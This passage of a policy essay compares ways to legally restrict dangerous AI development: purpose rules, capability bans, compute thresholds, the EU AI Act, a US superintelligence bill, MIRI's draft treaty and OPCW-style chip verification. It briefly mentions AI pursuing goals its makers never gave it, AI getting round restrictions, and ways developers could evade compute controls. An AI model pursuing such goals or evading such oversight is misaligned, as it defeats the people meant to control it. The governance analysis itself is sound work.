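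Lists and thresholds do go out of date, sometimes suddenly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given performance about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A purpose rule avoids this problem, but so would a ban on a result. For example, a law against creating any system that could destroy humanity contains no technical details to update.

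The comparison with chemistry fails because AI could cause harm that nobody intended. An army that fills shells with nerve gas knows what they are for, whereas an AI developer has to test a trained model to find out what it can do. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They note that many AI companies openly aim to surpass humans at all such tasks. The companies generally say they want to do good with the result, but MIRI fears that the system would pursue goals its makers never gave it. In that case, nobody involved would have had a hostile purpose, and the project would have passed an intent test at every stage.

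A law could forbid developers from aiming to build superintelligence, whatever their motive. Prosecutors could easily prove that aim today because companies announce it, but companies would presumably stop announcing it once it was illegal. The law would also miss a company that was only trying to build a better coding assistant but accidentally produced something far more capable.

The criterion's condition on type and quantity helps a little. A company that planned a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to build a translation tool would have to explain why it needed so much compute, just as a factory would have to explain a large surplus of a poison. But a company building a general assistant can justify almost any amount of compute, because more compute usually makes a better assistant. The condition works best for narrow systems, which are not the ones MIRI worries about.

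A purpose rule would still apply to people who intend harm, such as a gang that trains a model to hack into hospital computers, though ordinary criminal law mostly covers them already.

### Banning a capability instead

Lawmakers could respond by banning the dangerous result regardless of intent, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear explosives. An inspector can recognise a nuclear explosive from its design before anyone sets it off, whereas nobody can read a model's abilities from its code. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they concede that no one can confidently predict this before training. They limit training compute instead because a developer can estimate it in advance.

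Tests on a finished model come late, because the weights already exist and somebody may have copied them. The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that rewording the questions can change a model's score significantly. They quote the British government's AI institute, which said its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

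Scholefield and colleagues also describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model failing a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions well does not show that a model can help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would settle the question for politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make the developer provide evidence of safety. That seems fairer to the public, but if no test can certify safety, no developer can comply, and the rule becomes a ban.

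A law can therefore define the offence by capability, but its inspectors need something they can measure earlier. Legislators have mostly chosen compute.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets a compute threshold for a separate set of duties.

Article 5 contains the bans. A company may not, for example, build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer its employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on manipulative techniques applies if they have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is likely to. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by proving that it meant well. This is a sensible answer to the problem of intent where the harm comes from a particular use, because regulators can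 see the use and stop it. It would help much less against a model that was dangerous before anyone sold it. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses most relevant to an arms treaty.

The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of the European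 Parliament.

Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is legal. The threshold works like the chemical treaty's thresholds for declarations and inspections. It can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some extra paperwork, and the Commission can still apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. A threshold that determines what is a crime has to be more accurate.

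### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

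*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, has a wider definition that includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system about as good as a person would therefore be illegal under the summary but legal under the text that Stan describes. The summary lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

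The most disputed part of the bill is a list of six "precursor" traits. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. The traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that existing models could already do both. The article argues that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products.

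Reason also complains that the bill restricts systems for what they could do and not for harm they have done. That objection is weak, since the chemical and biological weapons treaties ban stockpiles before anyone uses them. Its complaint that the list is too broad is much stronger. Sanders and Casar may not mind that the list covers today's models, since they want to pause advanced AI, but the pause is temporary and the ban on precursors apparently is not. If the listed traits are already common, it is hard to see what advanced systems the new department could charter.

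The magazine's other complaint is that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A reckless person, roughly, knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Covering recklessness looks more like a strength, because it is the only part of the bill that deals directly with a developer who pursues a dangerous project for a harmless purpose, and it doesn't penalize a developer who had no reason to expect danger. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what the developer knew, such as internal test results.

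Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the current bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower ban would need a definition, which would be difficult to write because programmers at AI companies already use AI every day. The law would have to specify how much AI assistance to allow.

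### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has published two versions of its draft international agreement, one in the paper by Scher and colleagues and one on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both combine an outcome ban with numerical limits.

Article I of the draft forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Scher and colleagues contrast this with the international protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people but doesn't stop anyone from making a blinding laser by accident. They wanted their draft to cover accidents because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity, whatever its makers intended. No inspector could safely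 test for that, so the other articles cover things inspectors can check.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, gives access to the code and data, and waits for approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

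The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what many developers have already used. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that amount. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave room for better training methods, and compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships.

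The chip rules resemble material accountancy. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared buildings and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could keep working chips by reporting them as scrap. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

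Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, under the paper's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at half the maximum speed. Scher and colleagues admit that such a low limit would be hard to enforce. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

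Limits on compute do not stop researchers from finding ways to need less of it, so the draft also restricts research. In the version on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It lists five restricted subjects:

- better methods for creating the most advanced models
- training that is spread over many sites or suited to ordinary computers
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
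- better chip designs

An international agency would classify each activity as "controlled", meaning that governments monitor it, or "banned". States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. To check this, the agency might interview researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research.

*If Anyone Builds It* would also let a state, as a last resort, take "protective actions" against anyone who seemed to be building superintelligence, including states outside the treaty. These could include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines first. At least on paper, MIRI's rule would prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in 2003.

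### Choosing and changing the numbers

Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, as the spread of proposed thresholds shows. The international schemes that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

Whatever number negotiators choose, they will have to keep lowering it as training methods improve. Proposals differ greatly in how quickly they would let the number change. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 US bill set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose changing it, but only Congress could approve the change, by joint resolution. Miotti and Wasil suggest a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change a limit at once if waiting would be a security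 risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall by about 9 per cent in 30 days. It would fall more than sixfold in the 20 months that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took to decide on the Novichok agents.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators choose the new threshold by giving new models a broad set of tests. They would lower the threshold whenever a model matched an older one's score with less compute. If the new model needed a third of the compute, for example, they could cut the threshold to a third. Capability tests can be used this way because they only have to compare models, not prove that one is safe. The threshold would still need a safety margin, because regulators would lower it only after somebody had made the progress.

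### Presuming an unlawful aim

Article II of the draft requires the other parties to assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it violates the training limits and the technical body has not authorised it. This clause works similarly to the words "purposes unknown" in IAEA safeguards, which let inspectors act on missing plutonium without proving what it was intended for.

| | What somebody has to establish | What the law then assumes | Chance to rebut |
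|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Material has left peaceful use, or the agency can't rule this out | Nothing, since the purpose may stay unknown | Yes, the Board must let the state offer reassurance |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP | The model has high-impact capabilities | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| MIRI's draft, Article II | Unauthorised training above the limits | The developer is aiming at superintelligence | None in the clause itself |

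Suppose a hospital group trains a model to read X-rays, uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and never applies for an exception. Under "purposes unknown", an inspector would only have to find that the group had broken the rules. Under MIRI's clause, the group would also legally count as aiming at superintelligence, though it plainly is not.

Article IV already bans the run, so the clause's practical effect is on enforcement. If Anyone Builds It allows protective actions against activities "aimed at" superintelligence that also violate the treaty, and the clause presumes that aim. Other provisions reduce the danger to the hospital by requiring protective actions to be necessary and proportionate and by giving a state that receives a complaint five days to explain itself. Even so, a clause that can help justify an air strike ought to give the accused a way to rebut the presumption, such as opening the model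 and its training records to inspectors. A state that refused would deserve much less sympathy.

MIRI has a reasonable argument for some presumption of this kind. A government that hid a very large training run, when it could have asked for permission, probably had something to hide. Without the clause, the government could claim it was only building a medical model, and nobody could disprove this until training finished.

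The draft also avoids most of the "safe harbor" problem that troubled the biological weapons negotiators, because a small training run is not automatically lawful. The ban on superintelligence by any means still applies below the limits. But nobody would monitor runs below 10²² FLOP, so a developer who found a far more efficient method could use it there unnoticed.

### How the two versions differ

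The website version has institutions like those of the chemical weapons treaty, while the version by Scher and colleagues is closer to a deal between two powers that other countries may join.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus, and each member can veto the technical body |
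| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Training methods for those runs | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |
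| Size of an unmonitored cluster | Up to 16 H100-equivalents in arithmetic speed | The same, and no more memory than 16 H100s |
| Chip production | Monitored | Monitored, and the council may also cap it |

The memory rule improves on a limit on speed alone, which the cluster of twelve H200s would escape. That cluster has 1,692 gigabytes of memory, more than the paper's limit of 1,280, so inspectors would have to monitor it.

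The list of approved training methods lets inspectors treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research, without judging how dangerous the method is. But the list will go out of date as quickly as a list of forbidden methods, and developers would have to apply for approval even for harmless improvements.

The vetoes may well be realistic, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it. But they make it harder to revise thresholds quickly. If the technical body tightened a limit in an emergency, either country could use its veto to bring back the old limit after 30 days. Under majority voting, that country would need allies to do so.

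### A layered system modelled on the OPCW

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button, a system for stopping training runs above a threshold. They draw on several existing institutions, of which the OPCW is the most interesting for AI. On this view, chips are the precursors of dangerous models, and governments should control the chips instead of waiting to judge the finished model.

| OPCW | Closest equivalent in the proposal |
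|---|---|
| Declarations of chemicals and plants | A registry of chips and declarations by data centres |
| Schedules of precursors | Tracking of chips and the machines that make them |
| Visits to declared plants | Audits of large data centres |
| Sampling and analysis | Secure records made by the chips themselves |
| Comparison of trade figures | Checks of the registry against customs and shipping papers |
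| Challenge inspections | Challenge inspections of suspicious data centres |

A sealed processor next to each chip would count the operations behind every intermediate result and pass the total to the next chip. Added together, these counts would show how many FLOP went into the finished weights, which an inspector can't tell from the weights file. The hardware needs several more years of research. A simpler idea is to license each chip for a fixed amount of work, after which it stops until the authorities renew the licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think chipmakers could add this to existing chips within about a year through a software update, though a determined owner might defeat it.

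Each layer is meant to catch what another misses. A developer could split one large training run into many small ones, each within its licence. The receipts might then raise no suspicion, but a cloud company that checks who its customers are could notice that forty accounts belong to the same firm, and an audit could find the pieces in one place. The layers help less if they share a weakness. If a government hides an entire data centre, the receipts, customer checks and routine audits all fail, and only the registry, intelligence and challenge inspections remain.

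The OPCW's routine inspectors visit only declared sites, and its challenge inspections were still untested in 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who use the OPCW as a model for their proposal, therefore overstate its strength when they write that its layers make it difficult for a state to keep a covert weapons programme.

Al Ramiah and colleagues copy the OPCW's inspections, but they also leave out the general-purpose criterion, which is central to the chemical treaty. Under that criterion, a textile company may use hundreds of tonnes of a listed precursor as long as its purpose is lawful, whereas the Pause Button would stop any training run above the threshold, whatever its purpose. The proposal considers purpose mainly by having cloud companies ask large customers to document their projects. Omitting the criterion is probably right for a danger that may arise by accident, but it means that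 the chemical treaty is a precedent for the proposal's inspections and not for its ban.

### Cost, sovereignty, privacy and research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades, the United States would give up its lead, and investors would lose money. They think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses, and it is hard to disagree if the figure is right and the agreement would work. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000, or expects superintelligence to take a century, will think it absurd to accept them, and no change to the agreement's wording can settle that disagreement.

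Many governments would also object to rules set by other countries. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that France's AI Commission accused even President Biden's fairly mild executive order on AI of "reinforcing American dominance". They expect countries with young AI industries, such as Saudi Arabia and South Korea, to be reluctant to join an American-led system. Governments would object more strongly to MIRI's two-country council, since France, for example, would have no vote on limits that bound French companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised members without nuclear weapons help with nuclear energy. MIRI's proposal would let member countries keep their access to chips and existing AI, and deny it to countries that stay outside.

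Negotiations could also take too long. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American plan for international control of nuclear material to the speech that started serious talks on the IAEA, and another four before its statute took effect. They conclude that the main constraint on regulating compute is political rather than technological. That was optimistic even for 2024, because the chip mechanisms they rely on did not exist in a form that could resist a hostile owner.

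Inspectors need access to some information, which creates a privacy problem. Bernabei and colleagues would limit on-chip monitoring to a few facts, such as whether a run has passed the threshold, and keep inspectors away from the training data. They would also allow snapshots of the weights, which seems at odds with protecting privacy, since the weights are what a thief would want most. They expect companies to resist despite these limits. In 2016 Apple fought an FBI demand for access to a suspect's iPhone, and the FBI paid someone to break into the phone before a court could settle the dispute.

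MIRI's draft goes much further and would let officials examine, under supervision, all the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP. A Norwegian hospital that trained a modest model on patient records could need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector in its data centre, unless the technical body had granted an exception. The draft would require a log of what inspectors looked at and forbid them to take data away, but many patients would still object to the inspections, and European privacy law might not allow them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but reply that a race to superintelligence could leave the technology in the hands of one to ten people, which would be worse for freedom. They may be right, but their argument supports the monitoring only if the agreement prevents superintelligence.

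The restrictions on research are probably the hardest to accept. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but defend these as necessary, because a limit on compute would fail within a few years if training methods kept improving. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so the rules would not affect most scientists. But the website version's wording covers any improvement to the methods behind advanced models that makes AI more capable or more efficient. A university group that wanted only to reduce the electricity used in training would be doing restricted research, since the same method would let somebody else train a more powerful model with the chips they already had. A purpose rule would allow the group's work, but anyone could then use the method.
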